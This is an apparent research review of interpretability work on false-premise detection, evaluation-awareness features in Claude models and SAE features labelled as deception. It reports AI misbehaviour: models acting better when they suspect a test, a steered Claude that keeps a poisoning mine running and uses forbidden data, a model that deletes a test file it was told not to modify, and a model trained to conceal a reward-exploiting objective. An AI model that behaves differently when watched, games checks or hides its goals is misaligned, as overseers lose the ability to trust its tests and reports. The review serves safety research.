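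The probe in the last row was trained on SelfAware, a benchmark whose unanswerable questions are mostly philosophical, subjective or scientifically unsettled. It still scored 0.65–0.70 on CREPE, although on Gemma it scored slightly lower than asking the model. Much of what the CREPE probe detects may therefore be a general sign that a question has no ordinary answer, rather than a conflict between the question and a particular fact.

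Wagner also did not check whether each model could recall the facts that the false premises contradict. When a probe misses a false premise, the model may have failed to detect the conflict, or it may never have learned the fact. A probe tested only on facts that the model can recall might score above 0.7.

An AUROC near 0.7 is also too low for most practical uses. Wagner set thresholds meant to let the models answer at most 15% of false-premise questions. At those thresholds, the models answered only 9–27% of questions with sound premises.

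### Telling a model to check the premise

In a pilot with 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones, Wagner next tried an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Without the instruction, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false premise. With it, the model challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound ones. In one case, it said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B challenged slightly more sound questions than false-premise ones.

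In one condition, Wagner added the instruction only to the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspicious. In another, Wagner added it to a random 35%.

| Who receives the instruction | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound premises challenged | Qwen: false premises challenged | Qwen: sound premises challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
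| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Wagner writes that the probe "roughly triples challenge precision", but the figures show a smaller gain. With equal numbers of true-premise and false-premise questions, the share of Llama's challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. The number of justified challenges for each unjustified one rose from 1.3 to about three. If only 13% of questions had false premises, as in the WildChat sample, the justified share would rise from about 16% to 31%, so most challenges would still be mistaken.

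A model can also be right to challenge a premise but give the wrong correction. In an automatic comparison, only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises matched CREPE's own corrections. Some of the rest were probably right but worded differently. Others were confabulations, in which the model made up a reason for its objection.

### Corrections that disappear inside a task

The Model S request belongs to a set of 300 false premises that Chen and colleagues built to distinguish whether a model knows a fact from whether it states it. They gave each premise to eight models, first on its own and then in up to ten versions of a realistic task. The models corrected 80–99% of the premises when they were presented alone. The researchers call a correction suppressed if the model made it for the premise alone but accepted the same premise in a task. GPT-5.1 suppressed 90% of its corrections,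 Claude Sonnet 4.5 suppressed 31%, and Qwen3.5-Plus suppressed the fewest, at 19%.

These rates are high partly because a premise counts as suppressed if the model fully accepts it in any of the ten versions. Rates were much lower in a separate comparison of the parts of the prompt. In the condition that combined all the parts, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30% of the premises and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully accepted 4%.

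In the same comparison, telling the model who the user was and why they were asking raised acceptance by an average of only 0.4 percentage points across six models. A length limit raised it by 9 points, and a phrase such as "without any extra explanations" raised it by 10. Some of the prompts tell the model to leave out disclaimers, so a model that omits a correction is partly doing what the user asked. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from sycophancy because the pressure comes from the user's task rather than the user's opinion.

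### Was the error registered?

Chen and colleagues argue that the models still detect the error when they leave it uncorrected. Their evidence comes from 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone but accepted within a task. They compared the residual stream at the premise tokens in the two prompts and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer. The premises' surprisal, which measures how unexpected their tokens were to the model, had a correlation of 0.96 between the two prompts.

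This is weak evidence, because the test had little chance of coming out differently. Such a model processes text from left to right, so later words cannot affect the vectors at earlier tokens. In Chen and colleagues' printed examples, the length limits and the instructions about scope come after the premise. Only the user's background comes before it, and the background barely changed the models' behaviour. The vectors at the premise would therefore be similar whether or not they contain any sign of the error.

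A comparison with true premises is missing. If "2008" were surprising to the model in the Model S request but "2012" were not, and this difference persisted inside the task, that would be evidence that the model detected a conflict. A correlation between two readings of the same false sentence cannot show this. The model might also check the premise later, at the end of the prompt, where the instructions could interfere with the check.

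Attention patterns may explain how a task suppresses a correction. In the early layers, attention from the last token to the premise was about 0.6 times as strong in task prompts as in bare prompts. In the late layers, it was 2–2.3 times as strong. The middle layers may determine that the model will comply, so the later increase in attention to the premise comes too late to produce a correction. This explanation fits the data, but Chen and colleagues did not test it by changing the attention.

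Written reasoning sometimes gives more direct evidence. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before going along with the claim. In 43%, it selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. The models often registered some doubt, but general uncertainty is weaker than recognising that a particular premise is false.

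### Steering towards a correction

Chen and colleagues also tried to restore the missing corrections, with a direction that they computed without an SAE. They made 30 new pairs of prompts, each with the same false premise alone and inside a task. The direction at a given layer is the average difference between the residual stream vectors at the last token of the two prompts:

$$d = \frac{1}{30} \sum_{n=1}^{30} \left( h_n^{\text{alone}} - h_n^{\text{task}} \right)$$

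They scaled the learned direction $d$ to length 1, multiplied it by ten, and added it at layer 11 of Qwen3.5-9B, at the last token of the prompt and then at every token the model wrote. The model then corrected 58% of the 134 false premises it had previously accepted in a task. When told to check the facts, it corrected 21%. In a smaller test, it corrected 50% with the learned direction and 10% with a random direction of the same length, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the effect.

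The 58% includes replies in which the model expressed doubt but still used the false premise. The steering also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, from 78% to 61%. In Llama 3.1 8B, weaker steering raised the rate of corrections from 40% to 54%, counting only full corrections.

The larger problem is that the direction captures more than whether the model corrects the premise. The two prompts in each pair also differ in length, formatting instructions and the presence of a task, so subtracting the activations for one from those for the other mixes all of these differences. Adding the direction might restore the correction only because the model responds as though nobody had asked for LaTeX or a word limit. It might also make the model object to true statements, and Chen and colleagues report no steering results on sound premises that would rule this out.

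The direction did not produce a correction for the Model S request, but another method did. That method uses the change in attention between early and late layers to find the premise's tokens, then adds their average vector to the last token near the end of the model. It corrected 33% of the premises overall, and worked better on wrong details about real things (43%) than on invented events (15%). The direction worked about equally well on both (61% and 55%).

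Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B passages of text with questions that the passages did or did not answer. To find a direction for unanswerable questions, they built mean-difference directions at many layers and positions, then kept the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable".

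Adding the chosen direction at full strength made the models decline 97% of the unanswerable questions, but also 95% of the answerable ones. It controls whether the models decline, but doesn't help them distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. When Lavi and colleagues used the direction as a detector on CREPE, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 36–46% with the original thresholds. Resetting the threshold for CREPE raised the score to 59–62%.

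### The nearest SAE results

No published study appears to have tested an SAE feature on premise rejection itself, though several come close. Lindsey and colleagues studied the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku mainly with unfamiliar names, but these features are also active when the assistant questions a premise. Nobody has measured how well they separate false premises from sound ones. Wagner also uses SAE features, but in a separate test, where 16 features in Gemma 2 2B detect countries the model knows little about.

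Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a related problem. They searched SAEs with 131,000 features for single features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions in Gemma 2. On SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, the best features were about 80% accurate and a linear probe about 90%.

Several features found on SQuAD worked well on equations with undefined variables but did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. An earlier layer contained good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and questions about celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them. Combining more features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. A search for premise features in one dataset could likewise miss a good feature or find one that works only on that dataset.

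*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that correct themselves after steering has pushed them off topic. The researchers compared prompts followed by matching replies with prompts followed by replies to something else, and found 26 SAE features whose activity differed. About half were more active on the mismatched replies and the rest were less active, so the researchers did not call them off-topic detectors. They also distrusted the features' automatic labels. These features compare a reply with its prompt, whereas a feature for false premises would have to compare a question with a remembered fact.

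### An experiment to find a premise feature

Existing results suggest a way to look for such a feature. The experiment proposed below could start with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have public SAEs, and use Wagner's probes as a baseline.

The researchers would first check that the model has learned the relevant facts by asking for each one several times in neutral words and keeping only those it gets right every time. Then a failure to respond to the false premise cannot be due to a fact the model hasn't learned.

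Next come matched questions that differ only in whether the premise is true. The Tesla example supplies four:

| | "...when it launched in 2008?" | "...when it launched in 2012?" |
|---|---|---|
| "What was new about the Model S..." | False | Sound |
| "What was new about the Roadster..." | Sound | False |

A feature for "2008" or for the Model S cannot separate questions with false premises from those with true ones, because neither the year nor the car alone determines whether the premise is true. The researchers would record every feature at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, so the wording of a correction cannot affect which features they choose. They would choose the features that best separate the two kinds of question on some topics, then test them on other topics.

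A feature could still separate these questions for the wrong reason, so each likely confusion needs its own control.

| What the feature might track instead | Control question | A premise feature should be |
|---|---|---|
| A mismatched car and year | "Since the Model S did not launch in 2008, what was Tesla selling then?" | Inactive |
| Negation words | The same question, and "Why did the Model S not launch in 2012?" | Inactive on the first, active on the second |
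| Polite disagreement | "I prefer the Roadster to the Model S. Please argue the other side." | Inactive |
| Refusal | "How can I steal a Model S?" | Inactive |
| Unfamiliar names | A sound question about an obscure car | Inactive |
| Odd situations | "Why did SpaceX launch a Roadster into space in 2018?" | Inactive |

The premise of the last question is true, although it seems strange. The controls for refusal and disagreement matter most if the feature was found by comparing replies, because a model that corrects a premise is also declining to do what the user asked.

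Passing these tests would show that the feature detects the conflict, but not that it leads to a correction. To test that, researchers could place each question both in a plain prompt and in a task like those of Chen and colleagues. A feature that detects the conflict should be active on false premises in both settings, even when the model doesn't correct them, whereas a feature for the decision to correct should be active only when a correction follows. The sound questions should also appear in both settings, because otherwise a feature for LaTeX instructions or word limits could be mistaken for a feature for compliance.

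The final step is to change the feature while the model runs. Ablating it should make the model correct fewer false premises, and raising it to values seen on other false-premise questions should restore some suppressed corrections. Making the same changes to random features provides a baseline. A judge given both the false assumption and the right answer, as in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, can check whether the reply corrects that assumption.

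The researchers would also have to count objections to sound questions. Suppose raising the feature made the model correct 50% of false-premise questions instead of 20%, but also object to 30% of sound questions instead of 5%. If 13% of questions had false premises, the model would make about 4 more useful corrections and 22 more mistaken objections per 100 questions.

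## Features for suspecting that a situation is fake

A model can check the claim in the Model S request against a fact it has learned, but when it doubts a whole scenario, there may be no such fact. In one Anthropic test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model plays an AI assistant that has been sharing its company's techniques with students. It reads in emails that a compliance scan could expose this, and that a maintenance window would let it delete the files without a log entry. The company is made up, so nothing the model has learned contradicts the emails. The model may still treat the people, the emails and the stakes as invented.

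Doubt about a premise and doubt about the whole situation can occur separately. A real customer can ask a question with a false premise, and the background facts in an invented scenario can all be accurate. A model that doubts the scenario may say so, refuse to take part, or just behave more carefully than usual.

If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, the test overstates how well it will behave in real use. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness, which is verbalised when the model mentions it and unverbalised when only the model's internal activity suggests it. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the testing report released with the model, reports a separate score for false-premise questions and a search for evaluation awareness using SAE features.

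### Four features in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the SAE worked about as well on other snapshots. They then gave the same sets of prompts to an early snapshot and the final model, and ranked features by how much their average activation per token had risen.

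Four of the features that rose on tests of misbehaviour seemed to concern unreal or test-like content. The table gives each feature's rank among those that rose most, with a dash if it was outside the top ten.

| Feature label | What it responds to or promotes | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | False statements and made-up terms; promotes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
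| Machine-generated text | Boilerplate, nonsense and synthetic text; promotes "lorem", from "lorem ipsum" | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | Discussions of AI safety and websites such as LessWrong | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | Promotes "fictional" | – | 7 | – | – |

Honeypots are invented scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong, often for its own benefit. Their result is the cleanest in the table because the researchers measured the features only on the prompts. The measurements for the other three tests included the model's replies, so a feature could have become more active just because the final model wrote more often that it was being tested.

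The rankings also contain features with no clear link to suspicion. The top ten for honeypots include features for colons in structured data, fragments of words and JavaScript code. The feature that rose most on the financial crimes test was for sexual roleplay. The researchers chose the four features in the table as the most notable, so the case for them depends partly on judgement. On ordinary documents, features changed very little between the snapshots, which suggests that the rise was not a general increase in activity.

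### What inhibiting them did

Anthropic tested 14 directions: these four features, six other SAE features with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four contrastive directions. Each contrastive direction was the difference in activity between two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

The researchers inhibited each direction by subtracting it at every token. Unlike ablation, this also changes the model's activity at tokens where the feature is inactive, pushing it the opposite way. The results therefore show the effect of pushing the model away from a concept, which may differ from the effect of removing the feature.

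| Test | Replies mentioning a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test significantly less often. For most directions, inhibition led to misaligned actions on 5% of the prompts or fewer, and for some it led to none. The highest rate was below the rate of about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

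As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. Mentions of a test fell less than with the chosen features, and there were no misaligned actions. Given that result, eight or nine misaligned actions in 100 prompts are hard to attribute to chance, though one or two could be. The comparison is fairest for the SAE features, because the contrastive directions had different lengths.

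The early snapshot was more sensitive to inhibition than the final model. Inhibiting almost any of the directions stopped it mentioning tests altogether, and its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's. Because the final model reacted less, the researchers conclude that training also improved its behaviour in ways that did not depend on evaluation awareness.

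The researchers also inhibited the directions during longer audits, in which another AI model simulates the users and the environment over many turns. Inhibiting either of two directions, one of which was the feature for fake or suspicious content, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. In one audit, Claude managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages downstream. Normally it said that this appeared to be a test and declined to play the role. With the feature inhibited, it continued to maximise production after a clinic reported 47 patients with acute poisoning.

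The features were much less useful for predicting the unsteered model's behavior. The researchers ran the early snapshot ten times on each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features' activations separated misaligned from aligned replies only slightly better than chance. Activations from the prompt alone separated them even less well. The features can therefore explain only a small part of why the model behaved well on one run and badly on another.

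### Gemma 3 and scenarios of differing realism

An informal experiment on Google's Gemma 3 27B used SAEs that Google had released for the model to measure how features of this kind respond as a scenario becomes more realistic. To find features for evaluation awareness, the experimenter wrote ten pairs of phrases, each pair in a different language. One phrase in each pair expressed the concept, and the other had similar wording without it. The experimenter looked for features that stood out on the last token of the phrase that expressed the concept in all ten pairs.

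Because the phrases are in ten languages, the features are unlikely to be responding to just one English word or sentence pattern. They could still be responding to the topic of testing, which the phrases would share in any language.

The experimenter then added up the features' activations on four attempts to get Gemma to misbehave. The attempts all had the same number of tokens, so differences in length could not affect the totals. The experimenter had ranked them by realism before looking at the features. The total activation appeared to rise with how contrived the scenario was, and the most realistic scenario had the lowest total. But with only four scenarios, even a feature unrelated to realism would put them in exactly the right order one time in 24.

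Steering against the features moved Gemma's behaviour towards what the experimenter considered a more honest response, meaning one closer to how it would act if it believed the scenario was real. The replies stayed coherent, whereas when the experimenter steered features for a personal intention to murder, many replies became incoherent before the murder rate came close to zero. This comparison suggests that the two sets of features work differently, but it does not replace a random-feature control, which the experiment lacked.

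The experimenter also raised a more basic objection: steering is meant to show what this model would do if it believed the scenario, but if steering changes anything besides that belief, the resulting behavior is that of a different model.

### Later Claude models

The pattern was different in Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic removed honeypot scenarios from its training, partly to reduce evaluation awareness, but by the end of training the model still mentioned being tested about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A new SAE with about 3 million features showed no substantial rise in evaluation-awareness features on a sample of training transcripts. But on the blackmail test and a similar test about framing someone for a crime, a feature labelled "narrative storytelling prose" had the second-largest rise. The researchers suggest that the model may increasingly have treated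 these scenarios as low-stakes stories, but they call the significance unclear.

Inhibition also had weaker effects in Opus 4.5, and random features came closer to matching them. In the audits, inhibiting directions for evaluation awareness raised misaligned behaviour modestly, and inhibiting random SAE features had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers conclude that steering in any direction would probably have caused some of the increase. The result was clearer in the blackmail test, where inhibiting some of the chosen directions slightly increased misaligned actions and inhibiting random features did not. On tests of sycophancy and of helping to deceive a user, inhibiting some of the chosen directions improved the model's behaviour, but random features sometimes changed the scores by as much.

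Anthropic found the opposite trend for related features in Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Features for AIs in science fiction and for AIs explaining what they are became less active on misalignment tests during training. The steering experiments on this model used only contrastive directions. The direction contrasting a test with a conversation had the largest effect, moderately increasing misaligned behaviour in the audits. The same kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 produced slightly more deception and more important omissions than in earlier models, but the effect was still modest.

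Steering did not remove all signs of suspicion. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 almost stopped mentioning that it was being tested. But when the researchers used another language model to describe its internal activity in words, the descriptions still often referred to a test. A steered model may therefore still behave differently than it would with no suspicion.

An SAE can also miss the relevant concept. During training, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. Anthropic used a similar tool to describe the model's activity, and the descriptions for about 10% of tokens referred to a hypothetical grader, though the model never wrote about grading. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect that their SAE was too small to have learned one. In June 2026,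 Anthropic reported significant evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, some of it unverbalised.

### Belief or artificial-sounding text

The features might track either a belief that the scene is unreal or text that sounds artificial. The texts that activate them favour the second reading. The machine-generated text feature activates on boilerplate and nonsense, and the honeypots are synthetic, so it could be correctly detecting how they are written. The feature for fake or suspicious content activates on false statements and made-up terms, which can appear in any kind of text.

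The rise during training is harder to explain by style alone, because both snapshots were given the same honeypot prompts, and a detector with a fixed response to style would have given the same result both times. But the honeypots closely resembled scenarios Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have become more sensitive to their style without forming a new belief about them. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked. The researchers therefore think the model already had this ability early in post-training, and that training made it rely on the ability more.

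The inhibition results are the best evidence that these features represent a belief that the scenario is fake. Subtracting them made the model less likely to call the scenario a test and sometimes made it less careful, while subtracting random features had smaller effects. However, features that detect artificial prose would have the same effects if later layers used the prose as a clue that the scenario was fake.

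Inhibition might also make the model less wary in general. The feature for fake or suspicious content promotes "fraud" as well as "fake", so subtracting it could make the model less alert to real wrongdoing. In one audit that fits this explanation, Claude was training a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". In the published part of its normal reply, it refused on legal and ethical grounds and did not mention a test. With the feature inhibited, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The researchers consider it unlikely that their directions also encode ethics, but cannot rule it out. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic raises the related possibility that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would also do this in real use.

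Experiments that vary realism cannot establish whether a feature represents suspicion that a scenario is fake, because making the scenario more realistic also changes how it is written. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, face the same problem with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. The tool detects evaluation awareness less often when they rewrite inputs to be more realistic, and less often in real use than in tests. But they note that they cannot check its readings against the model's actual beliefs, which nobody can observe.

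Most likely, several of these features respond to properties of the text, and the model uses those properties, among other clues, to judge whether a situation is real. This would explain why inhibiting the features can change behaviour even though their natural activation hardly predicts it.

A better test would vary how artificial the text sounds independently of whether the scene is real. Automated notices from a real company are genuine but sound artificial, while a skilled novelist could invent emails that sound natural. A feature for artificial text should be active on the notices but not on the novelist's emails. A feature for disbelief should do the reverse, provided that the prompt has established much earlier where each text came from. To test for general wariness, researchers could inhibit the same features while the model sorts real phishing emails from ordinary ones. If the model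 then mistook more phishing emails for ordinary ones, the features would be doing more than marking tests as unreal.

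## Features labelled as deception

In the honeypot tests, the invented material came from outside the model. A model can also write falsehoods itself, even when it answers neutral questions about the same facts correctly. Judging by automatic labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "deception and betrayal", public SAEs contain many features that might detect this. But a labelling model works from texts that activate the feature, and it can recognise text that mentions deception much more easily than text that deceives. A feature with one of these labels could be tracking any of five things.

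| What the feature might track | Example | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | "I never opened the file," from a model that deleted it | Yes |
| Text about lying | "The salesman had deceived her for years" | No |
| Role-play | "I buried the gold on Tortuga," from a model that a user has asked to play a pirate | No |
| Denial | "I never opened the file," from a model that never did | No |
| False content | "Sydney is Australia's capital," from a model that has learned it wrongly | No |

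The lie and the honest denial use the same words, so a feature that depends on wording alone cannot distinguish them. Each published experiment covers only one or two of these cases, so most of the results can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Lying on instruction

The simplest way to get a model to lie is to instruct it to do so. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used three prompts to ask seven models whether simple statements were true or false. The neutral prompt only asked for the answer. The truthful prompt told the model that it was honest and should assess the statement correctly, while the deceptive prompt told it that it was dishonest and should assess the statement incorrectly. The table gives the share of correct answers on affirmative statements, such as those about which country a city is in, for five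 of the models.

| Model | Neutral | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 98% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 97% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 96% | 92% |

By these figures, Mistral hardly followed the deceptive instruction, although Long and colleagues write that all the models readily followed it. The SAE analysis used the two models that followed the instruction most often, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

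Linear probes could predict the model's answer from the residual stream under all three prompts. Long and colleagues take this to mean that the model still represents the facts while lying and switches the answer in its later layers. The probes are weak evidence for that, because the researchers trained a separate one for each prompt. When a model lies consistently, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that detects the upcoming answer scores as well as one that detects the truth. A probe trained under the truthful prompt could be tested under the deceptive one, where it would still classify the statements correctly if it detects the truth but get them backwards if it detects the answer.

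The researchers then averaged each feature's strength over a whole dataset under each prompt and compared the averages. In Llama, the averages under the truthful and neutral prompts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer. The averages under the deceptive prompt were different, especially around layer 16, and remained so on claims more varied than the template sentences. In Gemma, the difference was largest at layer 21.

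A few individual features switched on or off with the instruction. Long and colleagues looked at the two features whose average activity had changed most at each of three depths in Llama. One at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful prompt, while at layer 32, the last layer, activity was strong under the deceptive prompt and weak under the truthful one. Long and colleagues suggest that features in the middle layers suppress a signal for truth and that later ones amplify the deceptive answer. They did not steer or ablate any of these features, so the features' role in producing the answer is unknown.

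The features could also be responding to the instruction instead of the lie. The deceptive prompt contains "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly" with every statement. Adding "honest", "truthful" and "correctly" to the neutral prompt changed the averages very little, which is some evidence that such words alone don't explain the result. But the deceptive prompt also changes the task by telling the model to reverse its answer, which a model can do without deceiving anyone.

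Two comparisons would help distinguish a feature for lying from a feature for the instruction. Under the deceptive prompt, Llama still answered correctly on 10% of affirmative statements and 32% of negated ones. A feature for lying should be weaker on those answers than on the false ones, and a feature for the instruction should not. Researchers could also tell the model openly that "True" means false in this exercise, so that it still reverses its answers but isn't being dishonest.

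### Concealing and confessing

One informal analysis studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores replies during training, and to conceal this objective. The analysis compared replies that conceal the objective with replies that confess it. A public dataset for this model contains 3,573 pairs of such replies, one of each kind to the same prompt.

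The analyst ran the replies through the model, averaged the strength of each of 65,536 features over each reply, and tested every feature for a difference. After a correction for the number of tests, 43 features were reliably more active on the concealing replies, although at least one of those listed misses the stated threshold. In another set of paired replies, the 43 showed no such difference between replies that exploited the flaws and replies that did not, so they do not distinguish just any two sets of replies. Their difference on the concealing replies disappeared when the averages covered the whole conversation instead of the reply alone.

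The published code feeds the model only the finished reply, without the question that led to it, so the model was processing text about itself and had nothing to conceal at that moment. Some of the features seem to represent style. One was most active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on replies that open by praising the question. The second feature also showed a difference about half as large in the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which has no hidden objective.

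Feature 33404 is a better candidate because it showed a difference only in the model with the hidden objective. Something about the extra training made it respond to these replies. It could still be responding to a phrase that the training made important, and the analysis did not use steering, which might have shown what the feature does.

### Lying to win a game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, studied lying in a setting where the model benefits from lying but is not told to lie. They adapted *Secret Hitler*, a party game in which a hidden Fascist leader tries to pass as a Liberal. The model plays the leader and receives an invented transcript that stops in the sixth round, when the other players demand to know which side it is on. It would probably lose the game by telling the truth. A law in the game forbids lying, but the incoming president can pardon offenders.

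All 38 models tested lied at least once. Each model played between 2 and 30 times, so this result gives little idea of how often any of them would lie. The lies did not depend on the political theme, since all six models tested with snails and slugs as the teams also lied at least once.

The researchers then looked at labelled features in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 while a model lied. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. Four others, labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts", stayed inactive during most of the lies.

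DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that automatically labelled features fail to capture strategic dishonesty. However, the four labels seem to describe texts about deception, and a player who falsely says "I am a Liberal" does not mention deception. If the features track that topic, their inactivity was correct, and the mistake was to expect them to detect lies. The secrecy feature may also track a topic, since the game is about secret roles. A game in which the model really is a Liberal would show whether this feature responds to the lie.

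More surprisingly, steering did not stop the model from saying that it was a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. The team used Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE, searched the SAE's feature labels for deception, and steered the matching features down to −1 or up to +1 on Goodfire's scale. According to the abstract, the team steered more than 100 features, but the main text does not give the number of trials for each. The paper also reports that steering features for the model's identity often produced repetitive, incoherent text.

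As a comparison, the researchers suppressed a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas, which shows that the steering tool worked. This is a much easier test, however, because suppressing a banana feature can work by lowering the probability of a few words, whereas "I am a snail" is an ordinary sentence that is a lie only because of something several paragraphs earlier in the prompt.

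In a separate test, DeLeeuw and colleagues used 149 prompts that invite the model to trade on inside information. Some SAE features separated replies in which the model made the trade from replies in which it refused. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the features that did this best had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". DeLeeuw and colleagues read these as signs that the SAE captures ethical decisions, but they look more like features for the text of a trade. Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it, so this success does not offset the failure in the game.

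### Steering claims of consciousness

The best-known experiment with deception features concerns models' claims to have experience, which nobody can check. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told models to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding their output back in as input. GPT, Claude and Gemini models then described some kind of experience 66% to 100% of the time. After other prompts, nearly all of them denied having any, but Claude 4 Opus described experience after most of those prompts too.

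To find out whether such claims are a performance, Berg and colleagues used the Goodfire SAE to steer features related to deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B. While steering them, they gave the model the same prompt about focusing and then asked it to say honestly whether it was subjectively conscious. The paper hardly explains how they chose these features, but their web page for the project lists six labels. Three concern pretence: characters who feign behaviour, an assistant playing a persona, and instructions to keep up a role by "concealing artificial nature". The other three concern deceit: keeping up a cover story, "acts of deception and dishonesty", and "tactical deception and misdirection methods".

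They first steered each feature separately, with ten runs at each setting. The table averages the six features.

| Steering | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share claiming to be conscious | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Each run of the main test steered two to four of the features at once, chosen at random. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 runs when the features were suppressed, and in 16% when they were amplified. The rate without steering was 30%, so most of the gap comes from suppression. That 30% is uncertain, since it is identical for all six features and probably comes from a single set of ten runs.

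Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's claims to be conscious were role-play, amplifying the role-play and deception features should have produced more of them. It produced fewer, so the model may instead be role-playing when it denies being conscious, though they do not conclude that it is conscious. They also suggest that the features are part of a general mechanism for honesty, and they tested this idea on TruthfulQA.

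### What the TruthfulQA scores measure

Across all 817 TruthfulQA questions, the model's answers scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Suppression scored higher in 28 of the 29 categories that allowed a comparison, including health, law and economics. This is good evidence that the features affect more than what the model says about consciousness.

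The paper gives no score for the unsteered model. Suppression may have made the model more truthful than usual, as the web page implies when it says that the feature directions increase accuracy. Alternatively, both kinds of steering may have made the model worse, with amplification doing more damage. The experiment also had no run with random features at the same strengths, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

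The scoring also counts mistakes as deception. Another language model read each question and answer, without a reference answer, and had to label the answer either truthful or deceptive. But a model can also fail a TruthfulQA question by repeating a misconception it has learned. A lower score therefore means more false content. Showing that the model knew the content was false would require checking its beliefs, as MASK does.

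### Other explanations for the claims

Suppressing the features might make the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. To test whether steering alone produces the claims, Berg and colleagues repeated the steering after asking the model for a history of Rome, after asking it for ideas about consciousness, and with no prompt before the final question. The model made none of these claims in 20 trials of each condition.

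This rules out a push strong enough to produce a "yes" in any context, but a weaker one could have gone unnoticed. In the main test, suppression raised the share of replies claiming consciousness from about 0.30 to 0.96, which multiplies the odds by 56. If the model normally made that claim in one of every 10,000 replies to the other prompts, the same multiplier would raise the rate to only about 0.6%, and 60 trials would probably contain no claims. Asking whether the model lacks experience would be a more informative test, because "yes" would then be the denial.

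Another possibility is that suppression weakens the model's training to deny being conscious. To check whether it weakens training in general, Berg and colleagues asked for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content while steering. On a scale from 1 to 5, harmfulness under suppression stayed between 1.00 and 1.35, so suppression did not undo the model's safety training in general. It could still have weakened the trained denial, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out some interference of this kind. Amplification raised toxicity from 1.00 to 2.05 in the same test, which the researchers play down but which shows that these features affect more than honesty.

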